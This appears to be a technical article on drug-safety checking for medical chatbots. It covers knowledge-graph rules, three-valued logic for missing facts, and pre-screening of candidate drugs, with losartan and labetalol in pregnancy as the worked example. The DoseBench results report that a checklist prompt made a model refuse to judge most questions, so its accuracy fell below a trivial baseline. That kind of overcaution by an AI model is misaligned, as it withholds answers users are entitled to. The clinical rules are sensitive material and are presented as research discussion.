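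Drugs that people buy without a prescription are even easier to miss. Kousar and colleagues cite a survey of 21,000 American adults, 22.3% of whom had taken ibuprofen in the previous week. Ibuprofen interacts with losartan, but a check that relies on prescriptions would miss this interaction. A chatbot can ask about painkillers by name, which should work better than asking about "medicines" because some people don't think of ibuprofen as a medicine.

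### When a fact is missing

A chatbot that asked for every missing fact would tire its users. To decide whether a fact matters, the software can run the check with each possible value. If the verdict is always the same, it doesn't need to ask. For example, losartan may be acceptable for a 30-year-old woman who is not pregnant but is ruled out if she is 30 weeks pregnant, so the software needs to ask her about pregnancy but can skip the question for a 50-year-old man.

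Asking is usually the best option in a chat, because the patient is there to answer. The question "Could you be pregnant, or are you trying to be?" will catch more cases than "Are you pregnant?" Clinics can make such questions routine. *Promoting Safe Prescribing in Primary Care With a Contraceptive Vital Sign* (2012) describes a trial of regularly assessing women's pregnancy plans and contraceptive use, much as nurses measure blood pressure. But a woman cannot report a pregnancy she doesn't know about, so the most dangerous drugs may require a test.

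Software can instead assume that a contraindication may apply unless the patient's record rules it out. The record system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs has such a rule for pregnancy. WorldVistA's *VA-WH HIRISK MEDS (EXTREME RISK) PREG RULE* documents a 2015 version marked as in testing. The rule covers category X drugs and applies to all women aged 10 to 52, except those with a recorded hysterectomy or sterilization. Doctors see a message to exclude pregnancy before the patient receives the drug. WorldVistA's *VA-WH HIRISK MEDS (MODERATE/HIGH RISK) PREG RULE* applies to the same women but covers less dangerous drugs and gives a milder warning.

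These rules protect women whose pregnancies are missing from the record, but most of the women they cover are not pregnant. If 4 in 100 were pregnant, a program that blocked the drug would withhold it from 96 women who could take it. The veterans' rule is more reasonable because the doctor can check with a pregnancy test.

The remaining option is to report that a fact is missing, as PharmGraph-Auditor does for kidney results. This suits facts the patient is unlikely to know, if a doctor or pharmacist receives the report and can order a test. In a chat without a clinician, the system can only explain what is missing and refer the patient to someone who can find out.

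Language models often answer without doing any of these things. DoseBench, Kousar and colleagues' set of 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, includes 42 that the models should have declined to settle, mostly because a necessary fact was missing. In one, a person asks whether to take another 500 mg of acetaminophen because the first 500 mg didn't help, but doesn't mention when they took it. The eight models recognized between 7.1% and 78.6% of the 42 questions as impossible to judge. They also approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labels prohibit.

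The researchers then tried using a checklist in the prompt to remind the models to consider the strength, earlier doses, timing and missing information. They also tried adding the dosing facts from the labels. The table gives the results for the two newest models, in percent.

| Model | Added to the question | Accuracy | Unanswerable questions recognized | Prohibited doses approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
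| GPT-5.4-mini | nothing | 62.2 | 69.0 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | checklist | 30.9 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | drug facts | 65.7 | 33.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | both | 60.4 | 71.4 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | nothing | 54.8 | 78.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | checklist | 42.6 | 95.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | drug facts | 67.0 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | both | 62.2 | 76.2 | 12.3 |

With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but mainly because it refused to judge, and its accuracy fell below the 32.2% that a program would score by always answering "yes". With the drug facts, it recognized only half as many of the unanswerable questions as before. There were only 42 such questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but six of the eight models got worse at recognizing them. Adding facts from a knowledge graph to a model's prompt could likewise lead the model to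 apply a rule to a patient it knows too little about.

Ordinary software can reliably detect an empty field but is poor at filling fields from what people write. Kousar and colleagues also built a program that used fixed patterns to find drugs, doses and times in each question, then applied the label's limits. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and answered 13 of them correctly. A better design might use a language model to extract the facts and ordinary software to check which are still missing, though DoseBench did not test this combination.

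## Matching the drug against the patient

Software can easily compare a kidney result of 52 with a limit of 30 once it has both numbers. Finding the right rules for a drug is harder, because names vary and many rules cover a whole class of drugs. The software also needs to return a sensible verdict when some of the facts are missing.

### The matching algorithm

For each candidate drug, the software goes through five steps:

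1. It converts the drug's name to a standard ingredient and looks up the classes that the ingredient belongs to.
2. It converts the patient's facts to the codes and units that the rules use.
3. It collects every rule for the drug or for any of its classes.
4. It tests the conditions of each rule on the patient's facts.
5. It combines the results into one verdict.

Normalisation converts drug names to a standard form. "Cozaar", "losartan potassium" and "losartan" should all lead to the same ingredient, whose ATC code then gives its classes. emc's *Losartan Potassium 50 mg Film-Coated Tablets* (2026), a British label, lists the code for losartan as C09CA01. The first five characters, C09CA, stand for losartan and its close chemical relatives. The first three, C09, stand for all drugs that act on the renin-angiotensin system, a group of hormones that raises blood pressure.

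Patients also misspell drug names. In GAP, Zhong and colleagues handle variations with a list of synonyms and with edit distance, the number of letters that must change to turn one word into another. "Losarten" is one letter away from losartan, so the match is safe. But "nimedipine" is one letter away from both nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, and nimodipine, which doctors give after a brain haemorrhage. Here the software should ask the patient which drug she means.

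A drug's standard name can leave out the route of administration, which can affect whether a patient should take it. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for labetalol injection advises against using it in patients with chronic bronchitis, because the usual intravenous doses haven't been studied in them. Some labels for the tablets allow cautious use in these patients. The injection and the tablets share an active ingredient and an ATC code, so the contraindication rule needs a separate field for route.

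Medical conditions belong to classes too. Chronic bronchitis is a lung disease, so a rule about lung disease applies to a patient who has it. But if a rule covers chronic bronchitis and the patient has written only "bronchitis", the software can't determine whether the rule applies.

### The set of violations

The simplest output of the match is a list of conflicts, or violations. Let D be the set of candidate drugs, M the drugs the patient already takes, P the facts about her and F the triples in the graph. The set of violations V then has two parts:

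- all pairs (d, p) with d in D and p in P, where F contains (d, contraindicated in, p)
- all pairs {d, e} with d in D and e in D or M, where d and e are different drugs and F contains (d, interacts with, e) or (e, interacts with, d)

The order of the drugs in an interaction doesn't matter, so the software has to look for the triple in both directions. To apply rules about drug classes, it also looks for triples that start from any class containing d.

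Suppose the candidate drugs are losartan and labetalol, and the patient is 30 weeks pregnant, has high blood pressure and bronchitis, and takes ibuprofen. If the graph stores relative contraindications as well as absolute ones, V contains (losartan, pregnancy), (labetalol, bronchitis) and {losartan, ibuprofen}. High blood pressure doesn't appear in V because it is the condition the drugs are meant to treat.

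For a patient with 12 diagnoses and 9 proposed drugs, the search checks 108 drug-diagnosis pairs and 36 drug-drug pairs. Wang and colleagues report that the search took less than a hundredth of a second per patient in their system, SafeRx-Agent, while the language model took almost 28 seconds to propose the drugs. For each violation, the system records the drug, the type of conflict and the evidence, such as how many of the other proposed drugs that drug interacts with.

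Pairs are not enough for every rule. The one on losartan and aliskiren also depends on the patient's health, so the software has to test it as a logical condition. The British label rules out losartan if this condition is true:

takes aliskiren AND (has diabetes OR filtration rate < 60)

### True, false or unknown

If nobody has measured the patient's kidney function, the software can't determine whether "filtration rate < 60" is true or false. A program that allows only those two answers must pick one without evidence.

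Three-valued logic adds the answer "unknown". The table shows the result of joining two conditions with AND.

| AND | true | false | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | false | unknown |
| **false** | false | false | false |
| **unknown** | unknown | false | unknown |

OR works the other way round. The result is true if either condition is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown.

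Suppose the patient takes aliskiren, has said that she doesn't have diabetes, and has no kidney result on file. The part in brackets is "false OR unknown", which is unknown. The whole condition is then "true AND unknown", which is also unknown, so the software should request a kidney test. If she doesn't take aliskiren, the condition is false whatever her kidney function, so this rule gives no reason to order a test.

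The software now has one of three results for each rule, and it also knows whether the rule is absolute or relative. It can combine them as follows:

| Results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An absolute rule is true | ruled out |
| No absolute rule is true, but one is unknown | unknown |
| All absolute rules are false, but a relative rule is true or unknown | caution |
| All rules are false | no conflict found |

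The last verdict is justified only if an editor has reviewed the drug, because a missing rule can't produce a conflict. A designer could treat an unknown relative rule more strictly, but a caution with a question is usually enough.

Database searches can leave out patients whose data are incomplete. In SQL, the standard language for querying tables, comparing a missing value with a number gives "unknown", and a search returns only the rows for which its condition is true. A search for patients at least 14 weeks pregnant therefore leaves out a pregnant woman whose week is missing, without an error message. To include her, the programmer has to search for missing values explicitly.

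### The worked example

The example needs only a few facts about the patient. We assume the chatbot has asked about her bronchitis and learned that it is chronic.

| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy | yes, week 30 |
| High blood pressure | yes |
| Chronic bronchitis | yes |
| Asthma | no |

The software first collects the rules for both drugs. In Cypher, a language for querying graph databases, the search could look like this:

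```
MATCH (d:Drug)-[:BELONGS_TO*0..]->(x)<-[:APPLIES_TO]-(r:Rule)
WHERE d.name IN ['losartan', 'labetalol']
RETURN d.name, r.condition, r.severity, r.source
```

The first line starts at a drug, follows zero or more "belongs to" edges upwards, and finds the rules attached to each node it reaches, including the drug itself. The second line limits the search to the two candidates, and the third lists what to return. The software then checks each condition against the patient's facts.

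| Drug | Condition | Severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| losartan | pregnant AND week 14 or later | absolute | true |
| losartan | pregnant AND before week 14 | relative | false |
| labetalol | asthma | absolute | false |
| labetalol | chronic bronchitis | relative | true |

Losartan is ruled out, and labetalol gets a caution.

The losartan rules come from the British label, which emc updated in May 2026 and whose pregnancy rules match those in the Irish label. The labetalol rules come from *Labetalol HCl Tablets* (2026), the label from Bryant Ranch Prepack, an American drug repackager. It lists asthma as a contraindication, but its warnings allow cautious use in patients with chronic bronchitis who can't tolerate other blood-pressure drugs or don't respond to them, at the smallest effective dose. The software should show these conditions for use along with the caution, because a doctor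 might otherwise choose labetalol without considering an alternative.

Neither labetalol rule mentions pregnancy. PrescriberPoint's *Labetalol Hydrochloride* (2026), a reprint of another American label, reports that extensive experience in pregnant women has not identified a risk of major birth defects or miscarriage from the drug. It advises doctors to monitor newborns for problems such as low blood pressure and low blood sugar. A graph could store this as advice that doesn't change the verdict.

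The next table shows the verdicts after changing one fact at a time.

| Change | Losartan | Labetalol |
|---|---|---|
| None | ruled out | caution |
| Not pregnant | no conflict found | caution |
| Pregnancy unknown | unknown | caution |
| Pregnant, week unknown | unknown | caution |
| Asthma instead of bronchitis | ruled out | ruled out |
| Type of bronchitis unknown | ruled out | caution |

If the patient is not pregnant, losartan passes these rules. But under the British label, women who are planning a pregnancy should change to another drug unless losartan is essential, so a complete graph would have a rule for that as well.

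If nobody has asked about pregnancy, the absolute rule is unknown, and so is the verdict.

Three-valued logic has a weakness when a patient is known to be pregnant but the week is unknown. Each losartan rule comes out as unknown when tested separately, although one of them must apply. The software can solve this by running the check for both week 8, which gives "caution", and week 30, which gives "ruled out". Losartan is a poor choice either way, so the software can advise against it before anyone has dated the pregnancy.

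Asthma rules out both drugs, so the system has to check another candidate. NICE suggests nifedipine next.

A patient with asthma may forget to mention it but list an inhaler among her medicines. Labetalol can weaken the effect of common asthma inhalers such as salbutamol, according to the American labels for both drugs. If the graph stores this interaction, the software can still flag labetalol and ask her why she uses the inhaler.

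### When the label changes the verdict

The caution for labetalol also depends on which label the editor used. The label that PrescriberPoint reprints lists "bronchial asthma or obstructive airway disease" as a contraindication. Chronic bronchitis often obstructs the airways, so a graph built from that label could rule out labetalol for the woman in the example.

The two American labels probably describe the same tablet. Both cover a round, blue 300 mg tablet marked with the letter I and the number 130. Bryant Ranch Prepack's file is dated February 2026, but its contraindications section is dated November 2019, so the repackager may be using older wording. A program that checked only the file's date would wrongly treat the older text as current.

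Like the British label for labetalol, the older text is stricter in its contraindications than in its warnings. The contraindications section advises against beta-blockers, which include labetalol, in anyone with a history of obstructive airway disease. An editor who stored only that section would therefore record labetalol as ruled out for these patients.

A caution is still reasonable for this patient, because doctors have long experience with labetalol in pregnancy and a caution lets her doctor check how badly the bronchitis affects her breathing. But the editor should also record the stricter wording, and a chatbot used without a doctor should not recommend labetalol to her based on the milder wording.

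### Rules for whole classes

Label writers often attribute a danger to a whole class of drugs. The boxed warning for losartan, which DrugCentral reproduces, covers all drugs that act directly on the renin-angiotensin system. A generic losartan label published by the FDA (2025) also attributes the harm in the second and third trimesters of pregnancy to the whole class. An editor can store such a warning as one rule that every drug in the class inherits, just as ibuprofen inherits the warning about NSAIDs.

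Inheritance fails when the software misses a class-wide rule that covers a drug or applies one to an exempt drug.

The check is likely to miss a rule if the editor attaches it too low in the classification. Suppose the editor attaches the pregnancy rule to C09CA, the group that contains losartan. Tablets that combine losartan with the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide have the code C09DA01, so they don't inherit the rule, but their label, which Medthority reproduces, lists the same contraindication in the second and third trimesters. The editor can fix this by attaching the rule to C09, which contains both groups.

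An editor who defines the class too broadly causes the opposite error. The boxed warning covers drugs that act *directly* on the renin-angiotensin system. Labetalol can also lower high levels of renin, a hormone in that system. If an editor defined the class as "drugs that affect renin", the pregnancy rule would apply to labetalol, and the check would remove a drug that doctors often choose in pregnancy.

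Even a correctly drawn class can have exempt members. Bryant Ranch Prepack's warnings state that patients with chronic bronchitis should in general not receive beta-blockers, but then make an exception for labetalol. If the graph stores only the general rule as an absolute contraindication of beta-blockers, labetalol inherits it and is ruled out. To record the exception, an editor can draw an edge from the rule to labetalol and add a line to the query after the one that names the drugs:

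```
AND NOT (r)-[:EXCEPT]->(d)
```

The search then skips the class rule for labetalol and finds labetalol's own rule, which gives a caution.

An exception for a drug should override only one of its class's rules. If labetalol's own rules replaced all the rules for beta-blockers, it would lose any class warning that its editor had not repeated. A similar choice arises when a drug has a general dose limit and a lower one for patients with kidney disease. PharmGraph-Auditor makes this choice with a rule-selection tree.

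### The effect of coarser drug codes

Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of drug class can change the number of conflicts. They took the drugs doctors had prescribed in two sets of American hospital records, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, coded them at the fourth level of ATC, and counted the conflicts. They then replaced each code with its third-level parent and counted again.

Labetalol, for example, shares its fourth-level code with only a small group of drugs that block both alpha and beta receptors. Its third-level code also covers all other plain beta-blockers, so a conflict recorded for any of them can count against labetalol when drugs are matched at that level.

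The interaction score is the share of a patient's drug pairs that interact, averaged over hospital visits. The contraindication score is the share of drug-diagnosis pairs that conflict. A caption in the paper describes both scores as shares of patients, but the formulas define them as shares of pairs. The table gives both scores as percentages.

| Records | Score | Fourth level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
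| MIMIC-IV | Interactions | 30.13 | 63.98 |
| MIMIC-IV | Contraindications | 0.43 | 1.06 |
| MIMIC-III | Interactions | 24.60 | 59.12 |
| MIMIC-III | Contraindications | 0.23 | 0.57 |

The scores more than doubled between the two levels, although only the codes had changed. The prescriptions were the same, so the patients were in no more danger.

The contraindication scores look small because most drug-diagnosis pairs are unrelated. For a patient with 9 drugs and 12 diagnoses, a score of 0.43% means about half a contraindication among the 108 pairs, and 1.06% means slightly more than one. Checking with third-level codes would therefore flag a contraindication for many more patients.

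A short calculation shows why merging groups has such a large effect. At the fourth level, one recorded pair of drugs is enough for two groups to count as interacting. Suppose the same holds at the third level, and that merging combines three pairs of groups into one. If each pair has a 30% chance of an interaction, independently of the others, the chance that at least one has an interaction is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

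or about 66%. Real groups vary in size and their interactions are not independent, so the closeness to 63.98% is partly luck.

Wang and colleagues conclude that third-level codes overestimate risk. They are probably right about most of the added conflicts, though a few may be real interactions that the database recorded for one group but not for a related one. The fourth-level codes they chose can overestimate risk for the same reason, since fourth-level groups still contain several substances. Ibuprofen, for example, shares its group with naproxen and other related drugs. A check on an individual prescription should start from the substance and use a class only where an editor has decided that the rule covers the class.

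The best ATC level therefore depends on the rule. The pregnancy warning for losartan should apply to its whole second-level group, C09, while the bronchitis exception should apply only to labetalol.

### Testing conditions with logic or with a language model

Instead of writing conditions, a designer could give a language model the label text and the patient's facts and ask whether they conflict. Evidence against this approach comes from the related task of finding conflicts between treatment guidelines. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, April 2026) compared language models with a system that turns each recommendation into a logical rule.

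The rules come from 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that treat diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Each rule has the form C ⇒ A, where C is a condition on the patient and A is an action, such as recommending a drug or ruling it out. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 first matched the diseases, tests and drugs in the guidelines to standard codes, then turned them into conditions that a program can test, such as "has type 2 diabetes", and finally combined these conditions into rules.

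Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then compared the rules in pairs. Two rules conflict if a patient could meet the conditions of both and one recommends a drug that the other excludes.

One rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for patients who have diabetes and kidney disease with a filtration rate of 30 to 45. Another excludes the drug for patients with symptoms of low blood pressure. Each rule is sensible alone, but they conflict for a patient with all of these problems. Of the 2,594 conflicts the solver found after an expert had corrected the rules, 2,442 were of this kind, where some patients fall under both rules but each rule also covers patients the other does not. Only 37 were between rules for exactly the same patients.

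Xie and Du tested the system on 226 pairs of rules, 97 of which conflicted. For this test they used the language model's uncorrected rules. The table gives the results for finding conflicts, in percent.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 72.7 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 50.0 | 14.4 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 alone | 75.0 | 18.6 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with the solver | 82.6 | 89.8 | 86.1 |

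The first and last rows are the most useful to compare because they use the same language model. Alone, the model found 8 of the 97 conflicts. When it only wrote the rules and the solver did the comparison, the system found 87. The models working alone also did worse when Xie and Du added as many as eight unrelated rules to the text.

The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest. Xie and Du built the test from their own system's output, which experts then corrected, so the test was unlikely to include conflicts that the system had missed. This favours the system's recall. Some of the models' wrong answers may also reflect a different definition of a conflict. A doctor could read "recommended in kidney disease" and "not in low blood pressure" as a rule and its exception, but a model that answered this way would be marked wrong. All three models are now old, and newer ones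 would probably find more of the conflicts.

The solver also depends on the accuracy of the rules it receives. An expert checked 565 of them against the original text, and 19.9% needed correction. The most common problem was missing context, in 63 cases. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) might become a rule for all patients if the heading was lost. In 23 cases, the model misidentified a drug or failed to match its name. It misstated a condition in 14, for instance by reversing a "less than" sign, and changed the strength of the advice in 9, for instance from "avoid" to "contraindicate".

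The same mistake could easily happen with losartan. The British label advises caution when combining losartan with a beta-blocker, but this warning appears under the heading "Heart failure". Elsewhere, the label lists beta-blockers among the drugs that some patients with high blood pressure can take with losartan. A program that extracted the warning without its heading would flag losartan with the beta-blocker labetalol for every patient.

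An error rate of one in five is far too high for a drug check that nobody reviews. But if the rules are stored, a pharmacist has to correct each wrong one only once. A language model that rereads the label for each patient may make an error for one patient and not the next, which makes the error much harder to find.

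## Screening drugs before the model reasons

Before the language model chooses a drug for the woman in the worked example, a pre-screen might take losartan, labetalol and nifedipine from the graph's list of treatments for high blood pressure and find that losartan conflicts with her pregnancy. It can then add an advisory warning about the conflict to the model's prompt or delete losartan from the list. Deleting losartan is a hard block only if the model cannot name a drug that is not on the list.

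### How GAP screens drugs

GAP, which Zhong and colleagues published in May 2025, adds sentences to the prompt. A language model extracts the patient's facts from the dialogue and enters them in a few fixed fields, called slots.

| Subject | Slot | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | age, gender, blood pressure, pregnancy | as stated in the dialogue |
| Disease or symptom | state | affirmed or denied by the patient, affirmed or denied by the doctor, unknown |
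| Disease or symptom | past medical history | yes, no, unknown |
| Drug | taken, effective, recommended by a doctor | yes, no, unknown |

There is no slot for allergies or kidney function, although GAP can keep other details about a disease or drug as free text.

GAP stores the slots as a small graph with the patient at its centre. For the pregnant woman, the graph would contain triples like these:

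- (patient, has disease, bronchitis)
- (bronchitis, state, affirmed by patient)
- (patient, pregnancy, 30 weeks)

The software matches the names in this graph to entries in CMeKG, which connects the woman's high blood pressure to the drugs that treat it. The combined graph is far too large for a prompt, so GAP selects facts from it in two ways.

Neighbourhood prompts contain facts directly attached to something in the dialogue. A language model picks the type of fact the next reply needs, such as drug treatments, and then selects up to three facts of that type. For example, it might select the fact that losartan treats high blood pressure.

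Path-based prompts combine several facts about the patient. Medical professionals wrote patterns in advance for finding or excluding drugs based on a patient's condition. GAP searches the combined graph for matches to these patterns and turns up to three matches into queries. It then sends each query to medical knowledge graphs, a language model and an internet search. GAP includes the internet search because a graph rarely covers combinations such as high blood pressure in a pregnant woman with bronchitis.

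GAP checks for contraindications as part of its graph query. It looks up a drug's "contraindications", "interactions" and "usage", and excludes the drug if they conflict with the patient's graph. However, a template turns this result into a sentence, such as "losartan is contraindicated in pregnancy", which the model can disregard. The same prompt may contain the neighbourhood fact that losartan treats high blood pressure, and the model has to weigh the two. A patient with several illnesses may also have more conflicts than three path-based prompts can cover, in which case some warnings would never reach the model.

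### What GAP's results measure

Zhong and colleagues tested GAP on DialMed, a set of written consultations from a Chinese online service. The consultations cover respiratory medicine, gastroenterology and dermatology, so patients who need a blood-pressure drug are probably rare. GAP had to name the drugs the doctor had recommended. The table gives each method's average F1 score for matching the doctor's recommendations. The language model was DeepSeek-V3, which is now old.

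| Method | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| DDN, the best model trained on DialMed | 59.77 |
| GAP | 54.27 |
| GAP without path-based prompts | 48.90 |
| GAP without neighbourhood prompts | 43.89 |
| Plain graph retrieval | 42.44 |
| GAP with only the patient's graph | 36.24 |
| Language model with worked examples | 36.19 |

GAP did much better than plain graph retrieval, which adds facts about the medical terms in the dialogue without using GAP's patterns. DDN did better than GAP, probably because it had learned from other DialMed consultations which drugs these doctors tend to choose. The patient's graph made almost no difference by itself, and nearly all of the improvement came from the facts that GAP retrieved with it.

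These scores measure agreement with doctors, not how well a system avoids harm. Suppose a doctor chose labetalol for the pregnant woman. A system that recommended labetalol and losartan, which is dangerous in pregnancy, would have an F1 of 67%. A system that recommended labetalol and nifedipine, a reasonable alternative, would have the same score.

The results also don't show whether the exclusion step works. Removing the path-based prompts lowered F1 by about 5 points, but this removed the language model's suggestions and the internet results along with the contraindication warnings. To test the exclusion step, Zhong and colleagues would have had to switch off only that step and count how often the model named a contraindicated drug, which they did not do.

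Three experts sorted the errors in 30 bad recommendations, each with an F1 below 20%, from a language model that reasoned step by step without GAP. In most cases, the model had chosen a drug that suited the symptoms but conflicted with something else in the dialogue, such as loratadine for itching during pregnancy. In 30% of cases, it had chosen a drug that didn't treat the problem, such as the hepatitis drug bicyclol for dizziness. In the rest, it had focused on the wrong symptom. The review suggests that checking patient facts could help, but it doesn't show how many of these errors GAP would prevent.

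A pre-screen also depends on which facts come up in the conversation. Zhong and colleagues had GAP interview patients played by a language model and scored how well it asked the essential questions and obtained the key facts. GAP scored 0.63, compared with 0.78 for medical experts and 0.45 for people with no medical background.

### Removing drugs from the candidate list

With a hard filter, ordinary software removes losartan from the list of candidate drugs before the model sees it. Losartan will be missing from the list every time, however the prompt is worded, if the patient's record contains the pregnancy, the graph contains the rule against losartan in pregnancy, and the software has matched both the pregnancy and the drug to the right entries in the graph.

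The guarantee holds only when all of those conditions are met. Suppose the record contains the deciding fact for 95% of dangerous candidates, the software links the fact and the drug correctly in 97% of those cases, and the graph contains the rule in 85% of the cases that remain. The filter then removes

0.95 × 0.97 × 0.85 ≈ 0.78

or about 78 of every 100 dangerous candidates. The other 22 stay on the list. These numbers are invented, but changing them shows which step matters most.

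| Change to the example | Share of dangerous candidates removed |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| The record contains every deciding fact | 82% |
| Every link is correct | 81% |
| The graph contains every rule | 92% |
| The rule depends on two patient facts | 72% |
| The record contains only 48% of the deciding facts | 40% |

The fifth row assumes that the software must capture and link each of the two facts separately. The last row uses the share of pregnancies that Dutch GPs recorded as a coded diagnosis. With records that poor, even a perfect graph would raise the share removed only to 47%, so the designers should start by asking patients whether they are pregnant.

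An advisory warning also depends on the model following it. If the model follows 90% of the warnings, the 78% falls to 70%. With either kind of screen, the model may still avoid some of the dangerous drugs that the software missed. The prompt should therefore not describe the drugs left on the list as safe, since that could make the model less likely to reject the dangerous ones.

*MDIA* (2026) shows how even a carefully chosen list of conflicts can lack a needed rule. It describes a medical system that must check drugs against the patient's state before drafting a document. If the system finds a danger, it refuses to write the document or adds a warning. Its short table of conflicts includes ACE inhibitors in pregnancy. Losartan poses the same danger to a fetus but belongs to a related class, so a program that applied the table literally would not flag it.

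Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026), in *Medication counseling with large language models*, describe a prototype that screens emergency contraceptive pills for customers of a Finnish pharmacy. One language model talks to the customer. A second identifies her relevant illnesses, allergies and medicines. A third uses software tools to compare these with a table of contraindications and returns any pills she can take.

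Matching was difficult even with so few drugs. The table lists "Severe Malabsorption Disorder", but a customer is more likely to mention coeliac disease, so the researchers added a step to translate between the two terms. When a customer's term resembled several entries, such as potato starch and corn starch, an early version took the first. The newer version is meant to ask the customer which one she means. Sabel and colleagues have not yet measured how often the system gives the right answer.

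The design also relies on the language models to call the tools, a weakness that better matching would not fix. Sabel and colleagues warn that the models may skip a step when a conversation doesn't follow the expected course. The filter is therefore not a hard block, and ordinary code should run it on every request.

### When the model names a removed drug

If the model writes its answer as free text, it can still recommend losartan after the drug has been removed from the list, because losartan appears in many of its training texts about high blood pressure. The simplest solution is to have the model return the number of an item on the list. The software then prints that drug's name, or produces an error if the number isn't on the list.

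Another solution is constrained decoding, in which software blocks any text that could not lead to an answer on a list of allowed drugs. The model will always name a drug from the list, but the drug may not suit the patient's condition. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method can force a model into continuations to which it assigns low probability. Suppose the list contains every permitted drug in a pharmacy, and losartan, a blood pressure drug, is not permitted. If the model starts to write "losartan", the software might leave loratadine, an allergy drug, as the only option after "lo".

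Both methods control only the drug-name field. If the model also writes an explanation, it may call losartan a common alternative there, and only a check on the finished answer would catch this.

The patient may also ask why she can't stay on losartan. If the model receives only the shortened list, its input doesn't show that the software removed the drug, or why. The system should therefore also send the model a note such as "losartan removed, pregnancy in week 30." This combines a hard filter with advisory text, so the model can explain the decision but can't reverse it.

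A drug that the patient already takes needs separate handling. Removing losartan from a pregnant patient's list of new drugs does not stop her from taking the tablets she has at home, so the system also has to tell her to contact her doctor promptly. *PACE-RAG* (2026), by contrast, describes a prescribing system whose prompt requires the model to keep every drug in the patient's active history. If a patient taking losartan became pregnant, a model that followed this instruction would prescribe losartan again.

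### When no drug is left

A filter can remove every candidate, as it would if the list contained only losartan and labetalol and the woman had asthma. An empty list doesn't mean no drug is suitable for her.

When a prescription is empty, *PACE-RAG* instructs the model to pick a drug from those commonly added for similar patients. This guarantees an answer, but it is a poor rule for a safety filter because a model that has to recommend something may choose a drug the filter has just removed.

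A safer program would first look for more candidates, such as nifedipine and methyldopa, and check those too. If it had also removed drugs with relative contraindications, it could show those drugs to a doctor, along with the conditions for using them. If there were still no suitable drug, the program itself should report this and refer the patient to a doctor. It should never send the model an empty list and ask for a recommendation.

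### Interactions among the candidates

A pre-screen can remove a drug that interacts with something the patient already takes. It can't always resolve interactions between candidate drugs, because two drugs that are dangerous together may each be acceptable alone. Removing both would be too strict, and which one to remove depends on what else the patient will receive.

The software therefore has to apply this part of the check when it selects the final drugs. In *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026), several models discuss the patient, and then code removes the lower-scoring drug from interacting pairs until the total risk is below a limit.

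Screening drugs one at a time can give a worse result than choosing the whole set at once. Suppose a patient needs two drugs, and a model has scored four candidates by how well they suit her. Drug A scores 5, B and C score 4 each, and D scores 1. A interacts with B and C. A program that starts with the best drug takes A and can then add only D, for a total of 6. A program that compares all pairs finds B and C, which total 8. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (2026) compared the two approaches using the same model scores and limit on interactions. When the limit was strict, choosing the whole set at once kept more of the correct drugs and removed more of the wrong ones.

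### Retrieving drug facts for the model

Other systems look up facts about a drug, add them to the prompt and leave the model to check for conflicts.

Bang and colleagues published a system of this kind in August 2025. It uses the Korean government's lists of drugs to avoid in pregnancy, in childhood and in combination. The system searches the lists for entries that are similar in meaning to the question or share its words, then ranks the results and adds the highest-ranked to the prompt of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers tested it on 100 questions for each list, about half of which concerned contraindicated drugs.

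| Questions about | Correct without the lists (%) | Correct with the lists (%) | Contraindications missed with the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 52 | 94 | 5 of 50 |
| Children | 50 | 92 | 6 of 50 |
| Combinations | 51 | 79 | 21 of 50 |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for the system with the lists, but its detailed counts agree with those in the table.

The 21 missed combinations were all in the database that the system searches, because Bang and colleagues had taken the contraindicated pairs from it. A program that converted both drug names to codes and looked up the pair should have found nearly all of them. The system instead searched for similar text, which works less well when the right entry has to match two drugs. When the search found no matching entry, the model usually answered that the combination was not contraindicated.

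*A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* describes a system that handles failed searches more safely, by reporting "insufficient evidence" when the graph cannot adequately support an answer. On 80 questions about topics such as treatment, dosing and contraindications, the system's mean accuracy score was 3.05, compared with 2.02 for the language model alone.

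The Korean system also has no patient record. It answers whether "a pregnant woman" can take a drug, without accounting for how many weeks pregnant she is or what else she takes. It would give the same answer for losartan in week 8 and week 30.

*A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes DrugGPT, which divides the work among three language models. The first identifies the diseases, symptoms and drugs in a question and decides what information it needs. The second finds that information in a graph of diseases, symptoms and drugs, which the researchers built from the research database PubMed, Drugs.com and the website of Britain's National Health Service. The third writes the answer and cites its sources.

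The graph links each drug to eight categories of information, including dosage, side effects and interactions, but not contraindications. The danger of losartan in pregnancy would have to appear under another heading, such as the drug's description. This is a particular problem because the prompt instructs the last model to "only use the knowledge provided". If the retrieved text left out the danger, the model would be under instruction not to use any information about it from its training.

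The table compares DrugGPT with two general models from 2023 and 2024, which had no access to the graph. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the F1 scores in the last row.

| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | DrugGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two drugs interact | 62.8 | 68.1 | 97.1 |
| Effects with alcohol and in pregnancy | 46.5 | 52.0 | 91.8 |
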